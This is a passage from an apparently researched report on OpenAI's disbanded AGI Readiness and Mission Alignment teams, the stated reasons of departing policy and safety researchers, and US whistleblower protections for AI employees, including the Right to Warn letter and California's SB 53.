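When the team closed, Pamela Mishkin's economists kept working on economics and began reporting to a chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage wrote that OpenAI would distribute the rest of the team among other teams, but Fortune noted that he did not say which ones. He was working with Joshua Achiam on moving "some projects" to Mission Alignment. He did not name a successor to his own post as adviser on AGI readiness.

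OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and merged it into its wider research, as Fortune (2024) reported at the time, and Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness on 23 October. Some reports of the 2026 trial confuse this sequence. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both teams. By her own account, Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 in a different job and came to policy research later, but TechCrunch reported that she joined the AGI Readiness team that year.

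Superalignment ended five months before the AGI Readiness team, in the week its two leaders resigned. That gap makes a single decision to get rid of safety work seem less likely than if the two teams had disappeared together. Superalignment's staff also did technical research, which OpenAI could absorb into other technical teams more easily than work on sentience.

### Campbell's farewell and testimony

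Campbell stayed for a short time after Brundage left. In a published farewell message to colleagues, she wrote that with him gone and the team disbanded, she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside the company. She was glad that OpenAI had supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, and it broke her heart a little that she saw no place to continue it there. She was also unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture.

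She reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to "build AGI", because much remained to be done to make sure AGI benefited humanity. She asked them to seriously consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems it expected within the decade, and to tell the truth even when it was inconvenient.

On 7 May 2026 Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in his unsuccessful suit against OpenAI. She said OpenAI had been very focused on research when she joined, and people had often talked about AGI and safety, but it had become more of a product company. She testified that members of the disbanded team could look for other jobs at OpenAI. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and thought the mission would be difficult to achieve if nobody did that work.

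Musk's side chose her as a witness because her evidence helped his case, but she had given the same explanation for leaving about a year and a half earlier, in a friendly message to people who knew the team. She therefore probably did not shape her account to suit the lawsuit. Her testimony is more critical of OpenAI's commercial turn than the message was, though the message also mentioned changes that unsettled her.

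Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that significant funding was probably necessary, according to TechCrunch. The Mendocino Voice reports that OpenAI's side also asked whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

That answer makes sense if, as she had told her colleagues, the mission is broader than building AGI. A charity could advise governments or design safety tests without training the largest models itself. But OpenAI influences how others build AI largely because its own models are among the best, and tests for dangerous capabilities are most informative on the newest models. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI used recorded testimony from former director Tasha McCauley and former chief technology officer Mira Murati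 to show that its leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary. McCauley's testimony on this point was useful to the company because she was not an ally of Altman's. But a need for investment does not explain why OpenAI closed the team, since policy researchers use very little computing power.

### From Mission Alignment to Strategic Futures

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That was four weeks before Brundage announced his departure, so OpenAI did not create the team afterward to fill the gap he left.

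Accounts of the team's job differ. Platformer describes a team that promoted OpenAI's mission, whereas Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep its AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Data Phoenix combines the two, saying that the team explained the mission to staff and the public and also made sure the company's internal operations were consistent with it. Holding a company to its mission requires access to decisions and enough authority to object to them, which would have been a lot to ask of a team that had seven employees when it closed.

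OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment early in 2026, about 16 months after announcing it, and moved its seven members to other teams. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the company said they were still doing similar work. Yicai also reported, without giving a source for either claim, that Achiam had lost the power to review new products before launch and that OpenAI had moved safety staff into its business lines.

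Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" in February. His job was to study how AI would reshape society and produce analysis to help institutions prepare, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老！* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. This is close to what Brundage had called the world's readiness, although the work was now assigned to one person. Achiam described the role as new and experimental.

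In May Achiam testified for OpenAI that, at a staff meeting in 2018, he had told Musk that rushing towards AGI was reckless, and Musk had called him a jackass. When Musk's lawyers cross-examined him, he confirmed that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. A futurist with that much at stake may find it hard to judge the company's effects impartially, which was one of Brundage's worries about working in the industry. The 2018 exchange is some evidence against this concern, since Achiam criticised one of the most powerful people at OpenAI to his face.

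Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving after almost nine years and that his last day would be 24 July. According to Yicai, he gave no specific reason but suggested that people could also pursue the mission outside a leading AI laboratory now that everyone knew what AI might do. OpenAI had not said whether it would replace him.

By then OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. In *That Untravell'd World* (2026), Ball wrote that he would start on 6 July and that the team would shape policy on frontier AI within the company. He told Axios that he would also work on OpenAI's internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). These two subjects roughly match the world's readiness for AGI and the company's own, so his team is the nearest equivalent to Brundage's since 2024.

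| Team or post | Period | Led or held by | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Assess and improve the readiness of OpenAI and the world |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Explain OpenAI's mission and help the company keep to it |
| Chief futurist | February to July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Study how AI will change society |
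| Strategic Futures | Since July 2026 | Dean Ball | Shape frontier AI policy and internal governance |

### Whether the work survived the team

A company can do more of a team's work after disbanding the team. If people who understand dangerous capabilities work alongside the engineers building a model, they may notice a problem months earlier than a separate policy team would. 智东西 reports that OpenAI spent the year to July 2026 bringing its research and policy staff closer together, and that researchers including Boaz Barak, Noam Brown and Adrien Ecoffet said they had taken part in policy work. A small readiness team might never have had that much of these researchers' attention.

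Work is most likely to survive this kind of move when another manager needs it. OpenAI has to test each major model for dangerous capabilities before release, and legislators keep asking how AI will affect jobs. There is no similarly urgent need for a paper on digital sentience. Campbell, who had worked on both kinds of subject, looked for a place to continue her work but did not find one. Hers is only one case, but Ngo and Adler also left within weeks of Brundage, and OpenAI could not redistribute the knowledge of people who had left.

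Duties can also lose priority when they move to a new team. Obsolete reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of a senior safety role in July 2024 and gave his safety responsibilities to another team. In Obsolete's view, this "effectively deprioritized" them.

Some readiness problems appear only when someone compares the work of several teams. Suppose the testing team approves a model because OpenAI can withdraw it quickly if it misbehaves, but the security team concludes that a foreign government could probably steal it. OpenAI cannot withdraw a stolen model, so the approval rests on a false assumption, although neither team has made a mistake in its own field. A busy executive might spot the conflict, but a readiness team could spend a week looking for such conflicts.

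A reader of Obsolete who had co-written a book on the Deepwater Horizon disaster compared OpenAI to BP. He wrote that BP had become very efficient in the Gulf of Mexico by removing redundancy, until nobody was left who could say "no" or even alert senior managers. The comparison only partly fits AGI Readiness, because Brundage could alert OpenAI's senior managers and board, but he was an adviser and is not known to have had the power to stop a launch.

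The board still had some sources of information after he left. In September 2024, OpenAI had given the board's safety and security committee, chaired by Kolter, the authority to delay model releases. The committee arguably gave directors more control over individual launches than any adviser could. But its work covers OpenAI's models and safeguards, so a director who wanted to know whether governments could cope with those models would have to ask someone else.

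Brundage had also made a habit of raising concerns, and some colleagues told him this was why they were sad to see him go. He replied in his farewell message that people almost always overestimate the downsides of speaking up, and that they had an obligation to do it. He may be right about the downsides, but pointing out gaps was his job. An engineer who does it a week before a launch has to interrupt the work she was hired to do.

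OpenAI's publications before and after the closure give a mixed picture. The company still releases system cards with major models, and its economists still publish, despite the complaints about their independence. In August 2026 Ball's team started a blog, which Ball (2026) introduced in *Introducing Intelligence Age* by asking how to restructure free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. That October, according to The Harvard Crimson, Ball urged a Harvard audience not to accept the AI industry's "silent consensus" that people are bound to lose their leading role in society to AI. Most companies do not allow their staff to discuss the world's readiness this broadly or publicly.

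OpenAI's own readiness is harder to track through published sources, as it was before October 2024. Brundage described the gaps to the executives and the board, but gave the public a one-sentence verdict when he left. Posts on Ball's blog carry a notice that they express their authors' views and not necessarily OpenAI's. The notice lets employees write about difficult subjects without committing the company, but it also means that OpenAI does not have to answer warnings they publish there.

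## The stated reasons compared

At least seven policy and governance researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and only Kokotajlo said plainly that he resigned because he no longer trusted the company. Krueger listed practices she wanted OpenAI to improve, Brundage wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and Campbell saw no place for her work after her team closed. Richard Ngo gave several reasons without ranking them. Steven Adler warned about the whole industry, and Cullen O'Keefe said almost nothing about why he left.

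### Ngo, Adler and O'Keefe

Ngo explained his resignation in a message on OpenAI's internal chat, which he then shared on X. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he wrote, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*. He told colleagues that he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. He wrote this on 13 November 2024, almost a year after the board dismissed Altman, so the period probably covers the dismissal, the exit papers and the end of two teams. He did not say which of these events he meant or who had failed to answer him.

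Ngo also divided OpenAI's mission of making AGI go well into two parts. Making AGI seemed to him well on track, but he had gradually realised how much harder it was to help it go well. This could be a complaint about OpenAI or an observation about the problem, which may be just as hard to work on elsewhere. The difficulty is a reason to leave only for someone who expects to do better outside OpenAI, and Ngo planned to do "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment.

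Transformer reported that he had "really enjoyed" his time at the company, and he said his concerns were not his only reason for leaving. But he ended by asking his colleagues for clarity about when decisions "actually serve the mission", which suggests he didn't think they always did. The Data Center Dynamics headline presents one of his several reasons as the only one.

Adler's January 2025 post reads more like a warning than an explanation. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him calling the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and when he thought about saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long. In the passages Nolan quotes, Adler does not say that this fear made him leave, although NDTV presented it that way in its headline.

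Like Brundage, he argued that the fear of rivals cutting corners puts pressure on even careful labs. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a Cognitive Revolution interview published in May 2025, he described a small example he had seen at OpenAI. When another developer allowed some use of its models without a particular guardrail, OpenAI took that into account in deciding whether to allow it too. The reasoning was that OpenAI would add little harm by permitting something people could already do with a rival's model. That may be true each time, but if every company reasons this way, they will all eventually drop the guardrail.

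Adler's complaint about the industry is partly a complaint about OpenAI. The company could not have ended such a race alone, but it could have supported rules that also bound its rivals. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, would have required developers of very large models to put a safety and security plan on record. A court could have held a developer liable if its model caused a catastrophe and the developer had acted unreasonably, for instance by ignoring its own plan. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "really disappointed" by OpenAI's opposition. OpenAI executives had suggested that such rules belonged at the federal level, but he did not believe they would have supported a federal version either.

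The race poorly explains why Adler left in November 2024. He had joined in December 2020, just as a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, and he had worked amid competition for years. OpenAI was breaking up the AGI readiness team that autumn, which fits the date better. He had also seen a change in how people at OpenAI described the company. When he joined, new staff learned that it was not just a research lab but also a product company. About halfway through his time there, a speaker at a safety event told the audience that it was not just a product company but also a research lab. Adler asked around and found that only about four of the 60 or 70 people there had been at OpenAI before it was a commercial business.

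O'Keefe left in April 2024, after about four and a half years in legal and policy jobs. Gizmodo quotes a post in which he says he is still pursuing "safe and beneficial AGI, but now in an independent role". He moved to the Institute for Law & AI, where his staff profile now lists him as managing director of research. A lawyer who studies AI could take that job without having a grievance against OpenAI. By "independent" he may have meant free of the commercial bias that later worried Brundage, but the word is also commonly used for work outside a company. Transformer nevertheless lists him with Kokotajlo and Saunders among departed safety staff, so a reader could easily assume he left in protest.

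### Would they have stayed?

These explanations can be compared by whether each person would have stayed if OpenAI had fixed the problem they named. The answers below are inferences from what they said. All seven had confidentiality obligations, so the third column covers only their freedom to criticise.

| Person | Reasons given | Freedom to criticise when speaking | Would a remedy have kept them? |
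|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Distrust of leadership; objection to safety practice | Free, because he refused to sign, but he expected to lose his equity | Perhaps in 2023, probably not by April 2024 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | No clear reason; "independent role" | Free of any non-disparagement agreement | He named nothing to put right |
| Gretchen Krueger | Objection to safety practice and to wider decision-making | Free of any non-disparagement agreement | Possibly, if OpenAI had acted on much of her list |
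| Miles Brundage | Limits on publishing; wish for independence | Standard exit papers no longer banned criticism | Probably not |
| Richard Ngo | Doubt that his work would do good, linked to unanswered questions; other reasons he did not rank | Standard exit papers no longer banned criticism | Depends on the answers |
| Steven Adler | Objection to safety practice across the industry | Standard exit papers no longer banned criticism | Not by OpenAI acting alone |
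| Rosie Campbell | Loss of a role; unease about changes at the company | Standard exit papers no longer banned criticism | Probably, at least for a time |

Campbell is the most likely to have stayed if OpenAI had kept her post, which it could have done at little cost. She wanted to continue the same work and said she could not see where at OpenAI she could do it. But the previous year's changes had also unsettled her, so keeping the post might only have delayed her departure.

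Kokotajlo told Goldman that he began thinking about leaving before the November 2023 crisis, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". He might have stayed if OpenAI had moved a large share of staff and money into safety research early in 2023. By spring 2024 he no longer believed the company's leaders, so a promise to do this might not have kept him.

Ngo's case is unusual because addressing his stated reason for leaving could have made him leave sooner. If OpenAI had answered all his questions about the past year, the answers might have either reassured him or confirmed his doubts.

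The test can mislead in Brundage's case, because the limits on publishing could have mattered to him even though lifting them would probably not have kept him. He also wanted to be independent and to be seen as independent, which is not fully possible for an employee. Similarly, a nurse with a bullying manager and a two-hour commute might resign over either one. Replacing the manager would not keep her, even though the manager was a real reason to leave.

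Four of the seven (Kokotajlo, Krueger, Brundage and Campbell) had at least one complaint that OpenAI could have dealt with by itself, but the remedies differed widely. Campbell needed a job, Brundage needed looser rules, Krueger needed better procedures, and Kokotajlo needed different priorities or different leaders. If OpenAI had treated the resignations as a single protest about safety and responded with, for example, a new safety committee, it would have met few of these complaints.

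### How far to believe a farewell message

In his farewell post, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about how much weight to give this statement in the thread *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*. One user wrote that such messages might not be very informative, because people have incentives to say nice things about each other. Someone replied that Sutskever could have said different nice things and left out safety. A user also suggested that "confident" might mean 95 per cent sure, with a 5 per cent chance that OpenAI's AI kills everyone.

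Sutskever's praise is harder to take at face value because he later testified about how long he had wanted Altman gone. He may have changed his mind, but if he hadn't, his mutual non-disparagement agreement would have discouraged him from saying so.

Praise from a departing employee is weak evidence of contentment, even when nobody is lying, because unhappy people may also praise the company out of politeness or caution. In a hypothetical group of leavers, half are unhappy, and 90 per cent of the contented ones and 70 per cent of the unhappy ones praise the company. A person who praises it then has only a 56 per cent chance of being contented, while a person who offers no praise has a 75 per cent chance of being unhappy. Criticism will be more informative than praise wherever most unhappy people are polite. By that reasoning, outsiders can learn more from Ngo's doubts than from his remark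 that he had enjoyed the job.

Former staff still had a financial reason to keep their statements mild after OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel their equity, because the company controlled when they could sell it. This incentive may have mattered less to some people than it appears. Beth Barnes, who had signed the old exit papers, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought having signed probably did affect her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

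Later careers can encourage either restraint or criticism. In the same discussion, a former employee who had been under one of these agreements argued that people who lead policy or safety evaluation work usually have an extra reason not to disparage AI companies, because they want to avoid looking partisan. Brundage was also considering OpenAI's offer of money and early access to models when he published his essay. Adler, by contrast, started a newsletter about making AI go better, and Kokotajlo published forecasts about AGI. A former insider with a warning attracts more readers than one who was fairly happy. But both men had worked on these risks for years before they had an audience to please, so the audience probably affected their tone more than their beliefs.

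Kokotajlo's first statement gives the least reason to suspect his motives, because when he made it he expected to lose most of his family's money by keeping his freedom to criticise OpenAI. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still have misjudged the company.

The audience also matters. Ngo and Campbell wrote to colleagues who had watched the same events and could have contradicted them, which should have discouraged exaggeration. Writing to colleagues also encouraged kindness, since people rarely list everything wrong with a workplace when saying goodbye to friends who still work there. Adler posted publicly about ten weeks after leaving and addressed nobody at OpenAI in particular.

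Silence is even harder to interpret. One former employee, who had left before the equity terms existed, received an email releasing them from non-disparagement. They noticed that it did not release them from their promise to keep the agreement itself secret, and asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning either. Kelsey Piper wrote in the same thread that about half a dozen former employees had told her they had been released, and that she was not surprised most people had said nothing publicly.

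Some employees stay quiet because they don't know much. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that even while he worked on AGI readiness, he sometimes found it hard to tell which models were coming, when, and what they would be able to do. He therefore thought outsiders should not take a lack of complaints from staff as a sign that all is well. People who resign and complain may also have limited knowledge, so they may describe the atmosphere on their own team accurately but be wrong about what the executives were planning.

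### What they said later

William Saunders, a technical researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and replied "no comment" when asked why. By August, he and Kokotajlo were saying publicly that they had left because they had lost trust in OpenAI. The company dropped its ban on criticism between those two statements, which may be why he spoke, or he may have needed time. Either way, a comparison made in the spring would have missed his reason for leaving.

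Kokotajlo also added complaints about publishing, which his short explanation in the spring had not mentioned. In August he described to Goldman a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He still had friends working on AGI safety at the company, so some of this may have been second-hand. Brundage's essay two months later partly supports him, though Brundage did not blame lobbyists for the limits on publishing.

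Adler's criticism of OpenAI became more specific but remained consistent with his earlier explanation. In his January post, he had blamed a "really bad equilibrium" among all the labs, and he used nearly the same words in the interview that spring. By then he was also criticising OpenAI's attempt to remove its nonprofit's control over the business, and had joined eleven other former employees in the court filing against it. He said he had taken the nonprofit's charter "very, very seriously" when he joined, and wondered whether that had been naive. He suspected that at least some of the executives would have liked to take more safety measures but felt unable to, though he said he was not sure what motivated them.

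Brundage, too, has written more harshly about OpenAI since leaving than in his farewell essay. Campbell's account changed least. In her 2026 testimony, she explained her exit much as she had in her message to colleagues.

Former staff may become more critical because they feel freer to speak, which would make their later statements more honest. Hindsight may also play a part, since someone who leaves for several reasons and then watches OpenAI do things she dislikes may come to remember the dislike as her main reason. Journalists and lawyers also seek out people with something critical to say, so those who left contented are heard from less. An early statement is usually the better guide to why a particular person left, provided the person was free to make it. Later statements are more useful for learning what that person had seen.

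### The estimate that nearly half had left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of some 30 AGI safety staff remained, a loss of nearly half. This figure did more than any other to make the departures look like a collective verdict. He told Goldman that the exodus had been slow and steady, and he did not think the leavers had coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

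Goldman's article does not explain how Kokotajlo counted. It names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. Transformer later listed seven more who had focused on safety, among them Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Saunders, and Krueger brings the total to 18. All 18 had left by the time Kokotajlo spoke, but a fall from 30 to 16 implies only 14 departures. He therefore cannot have counted everyone whom reporters described as safety staff, unless he started from more than 30 people or included new arrivals among the 16. He may have left out policy researchers, or the two people OpenAI had dismissed. With so few people, small differences in the count affect the percentage lost. It would have been 40 per cent if 18 of the 30 had remained instead of 16, and 53 per cent if 14 had.

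OpenAI did not comment before publication. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute the estimate or offer another, although OpenAI could easily have counted its own staff. Perhaps the company did not want to argue about who counts as a safety researcher, or its own figure was no better.

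To judge whether 14 out of 30 is a lot, we need to know how many comparable people left the rest of OpenAI over the same months, which Goldman does not report. The table shows how likely a loss of this size would be at different departure rates, assuming each person decided independently and safety staff were no more likely to leave than anyone else.

| Share of comparable staff who left | Expected leavers out of 30 | Chance of 14 or more leaving |
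|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 20% | 6 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 30% | 9 | About 1 in 25 |
| 40% | 12 | About 2 in 7 |

If fewer than about 30 per cent of comparable staff left in those eight months, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and something was probably driving safety staff out or drawing them elsewhere. If 40 per cent left, the loss of safety staff would be unremarkable. People often follow a manager or friend out, as Ngo followed Brundage, so large clusters of departures are more common than the table implies. The case for a problem specific to safety staff would therefore be strong if turnover elsewhere was 10 per cent, but much weaker at 25 per cent.

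It would be fairer to compare these departures with those of researchers who had been at OpenAI equally long and had similar offers from rivals than with the average for the whole company. OpenAI more than doubled its staff in the year to October 2024, and people rarely quit a job they have just started, so its overall rate would have looked low even if long-serving staff were leaving in large numbers. Some of the comparable researchers were leaving too. Transformer notes that the chief technology officer, the chief research officer and a vice president of research, none of whom worked mainly on AI safety, all left in September 2024.

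Even a high departure rate would not show why people left. Kokotajlo could not speak for all the others, but he suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. However, John Schulman, a co-founder whom Goldman names among those who left, wrote in his farewell that August that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. His statement warrants the same caution as Sutskever's, but "giving up" does not describe his departure, since he went to Anthropic to do alignment research.

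## What employees may say about risk: the Right to Warn letter and the law

By the end of May 2024 most of OpenAI's former staff could criticize the company without breaking a contract, but their confidentiality obligations still stopped them from showing anyone the evidence. American whistleblower law gave them little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and building a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. In the Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to promise protections that the law did not provide. California has since enacted part of their request, and senators have proposed a broader federal version. It is doubtful that either would have protected three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026 for how they handled sensitive information.

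### Dangers that break no law

An engineer who finds that her factory falsifies its emissions records can report this to a regulator, and the factory cannot legally fire her for it. A tester at an AI company might find that a new model gives novices real help in making a nerve agent, and that the company plans to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, she has no violation to report, and her employer can usually fire her for telling anyone.

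The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a patchwork that generally protects private-sector workers only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Two of the best-known statutes are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception.

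Confidentiality obligations widen the gap in legal protection. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so the tester with the nerve-agent result could not rely on it.

Federal employees have broader protection. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, they may disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that too few officers were patrolling a busy road near the capital and that accidents had risen. The government dismissed her, and in 2011 a federal board ordered it to reinstate her. Employees of AI companies had no equivalent federal protection in 2024 and still had none in August 2026.

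### The letter of 4 June 2024

Eleven of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* were current or former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, and all five had left the company. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. The remaining two signatories, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Kumar had left, and Nanda was the only named signatory still working at either company. Kokotajlo was the only governance researcher among the seven who signed by name.

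The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that the Associated Press named Kokotajlo and Ziegler as co-organisers. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the signatories without charge.

Their argument starts from what AI companies know and others don't, such as how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work. The companies have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, the signatories wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

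1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
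4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The principle about agreements responded to exit papers like OpenAI's. The word "hindering" would cover barring a former employee from equity sales as well as cancelling her units. OpenAI's promises in May had clearly addressed only cancellation.

Anonymity has to be verifiable because an employee who phones her employer's hotline otherwise has only the employer's word that nobody will trace the call. The signatories also wanted reports to reach people outside the company, because their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

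Open criticism needs its own principle because employees can raise many concerns without revealing confidential information. A researcher who thinks a published safety policy is too weak shouldn't have to file an anonymous report to say so.

The signatories meant the right to publish confidential information as a last resort. They accepted that people should not reveal secrets unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it first. A company that wanted to avoid leaks therefore had a good reason to build one.

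According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by directors and its own safety leaders. Altman was then a member of that committee. Neither the hotline nor the committee gave staff the anonymous route to a regulator or an independent organisation that the signatories had asked for.

### Publishing secrets as a last resort

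The right to publish confidential information is the hardest part of the letter to defend. An employee who publishes a secret can't take it back, and under the letter's wording she could decide for herself that the other processes had failed. The evidence may also be dangerous, since someone who wants to prove that a model helps people make nerve agents may be tempted to publish the answers that do so.

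This problem gets worse as more people know a secret. Suppose 100 employees know something that should stay private, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 87 per cent. When any member of a group can act alone, the most alarmed member decides for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A company that expects such disclosures may tell its safety staff less, and they will then miss dangers they would otherwise have caught.

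The same arithmetic supports the signatories' case when a secret ought to come out. If 100 people know that a company is hiding a serious danger, and each has a 2 per cent chance of speaking up, the public will probably hear about it. Silencing all of them would leave the choice to disclose the danger with executives, who often gain from keeping quiet.

AIWI reports that Lessig compared a right to warn to having fire alarms in schools. Schools tolerate false alarms because an evacuation does little harm. Publishing a weapon recipe could do great harm, so the comparison fits a warning to a regulator better than a public one, because the regulator can check the evidence and keep it secret.

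Chambers's case shows that a government can function under a law that protects people who go to the press. But that law does not protect disclosing classified information or anything else that another statute specifically forbids people to disclose. A similar limit for AI could exclude the most hazardous details. An independent body could also decide whether a company had ignored a serious warning. If the company had, the employee could publish the bare conclusion, such as that a model had failed a safety test and the company was releasing it anyway. The signatories wanted an independent organisation to receive reports, but did not propose that it make this decision. I think the principle would be reasonable with both changes.

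### The SEC complaint and the letters from Congress

On 1 July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint against the company. Under SEC Rule 21F-17(a), no one may impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to SEC staff, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract can break this rule even if the employee who signed it never had anything to report. The whistleblowers' legal theory also did not require them to show that OpenAI's technology was unsafe.

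The whistleblowers alleged four faults, which a later letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024), quotes:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained violations.
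- Staff had to waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The rule also applied to private companies like OpenAI, and the complaint had a good precedent on at least that point. In September 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy firm, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. But because the rule concerns securities law, it would help someone who believed that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety tests, and do little for someone who thought an honestly described model was too dangerous to release.

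The whistleblowers asked for enforcement even if OpenAI was already reforming its contracts, because they feared that AI companies would otherwise keep imposing a "code of silence". According to AIWI, nobody has disclosed whether the SEC took direct action.

The Washington Post revealed the complaint on 13 July, and Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman on 22 July. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports that they asked about employee agreements that might have kept staff from warning regulators. They also wanted to know how OpenAI was meeting its safety commitments and asked it to confirm that it would remove any terms that penalised people for raising concerns.

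Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July. He said that OpenAI had introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for staff to report concerns about AI safety or breaches of law and policy. He wrote that the employee handbook banned retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency. He also said that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, told them in May, and sent a follow-up message and updated documents in July. The summary of his reply in the letter from Warren's office does not mention the exception the company had made in May for mutual agreements. Either OpenAI had since dropped the exception, or the summary leaves it out.

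Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote the next day to ask for details of any SEC investigation and of changes to the agreements, and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), he also cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. A spokesperson had told the Post that the company did not cut corners, though the launch was stressful for its teams.

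On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone for making one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's signed agreement would govern if the two conflicted. This matters because the handbook's promise of freedom to report would protect employees much less if a contract could override it.

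Their letter also misattributes a quotation. They wrote that a group of current and former employees had announced in the open letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words are Kokotajlo's and do not appear in the open letter, and their footnote cites a New York Times article. The mistake attributes one man's reason for resigning to the whole group, including four people who still worked at OpenAI. Those four had signed a request for rules that any AI company could adopt, and may not have shared his view of their employer.

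### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

OpenAI's new terms bound only OpenAI. Lawfare, which AIWI quotes, pointed out that the law still let any AI company propose equally broad agreements. In September 2024, Saunders told a Senate hearing that AI workers urgently needed better protection.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models may no longer use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting such a danger or a violation of the act.

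A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues think the federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger suits AI better because AI's risks are uncertain. A tester who finds a worrying weakness may have no idea whether it could hurt more than 50 people.

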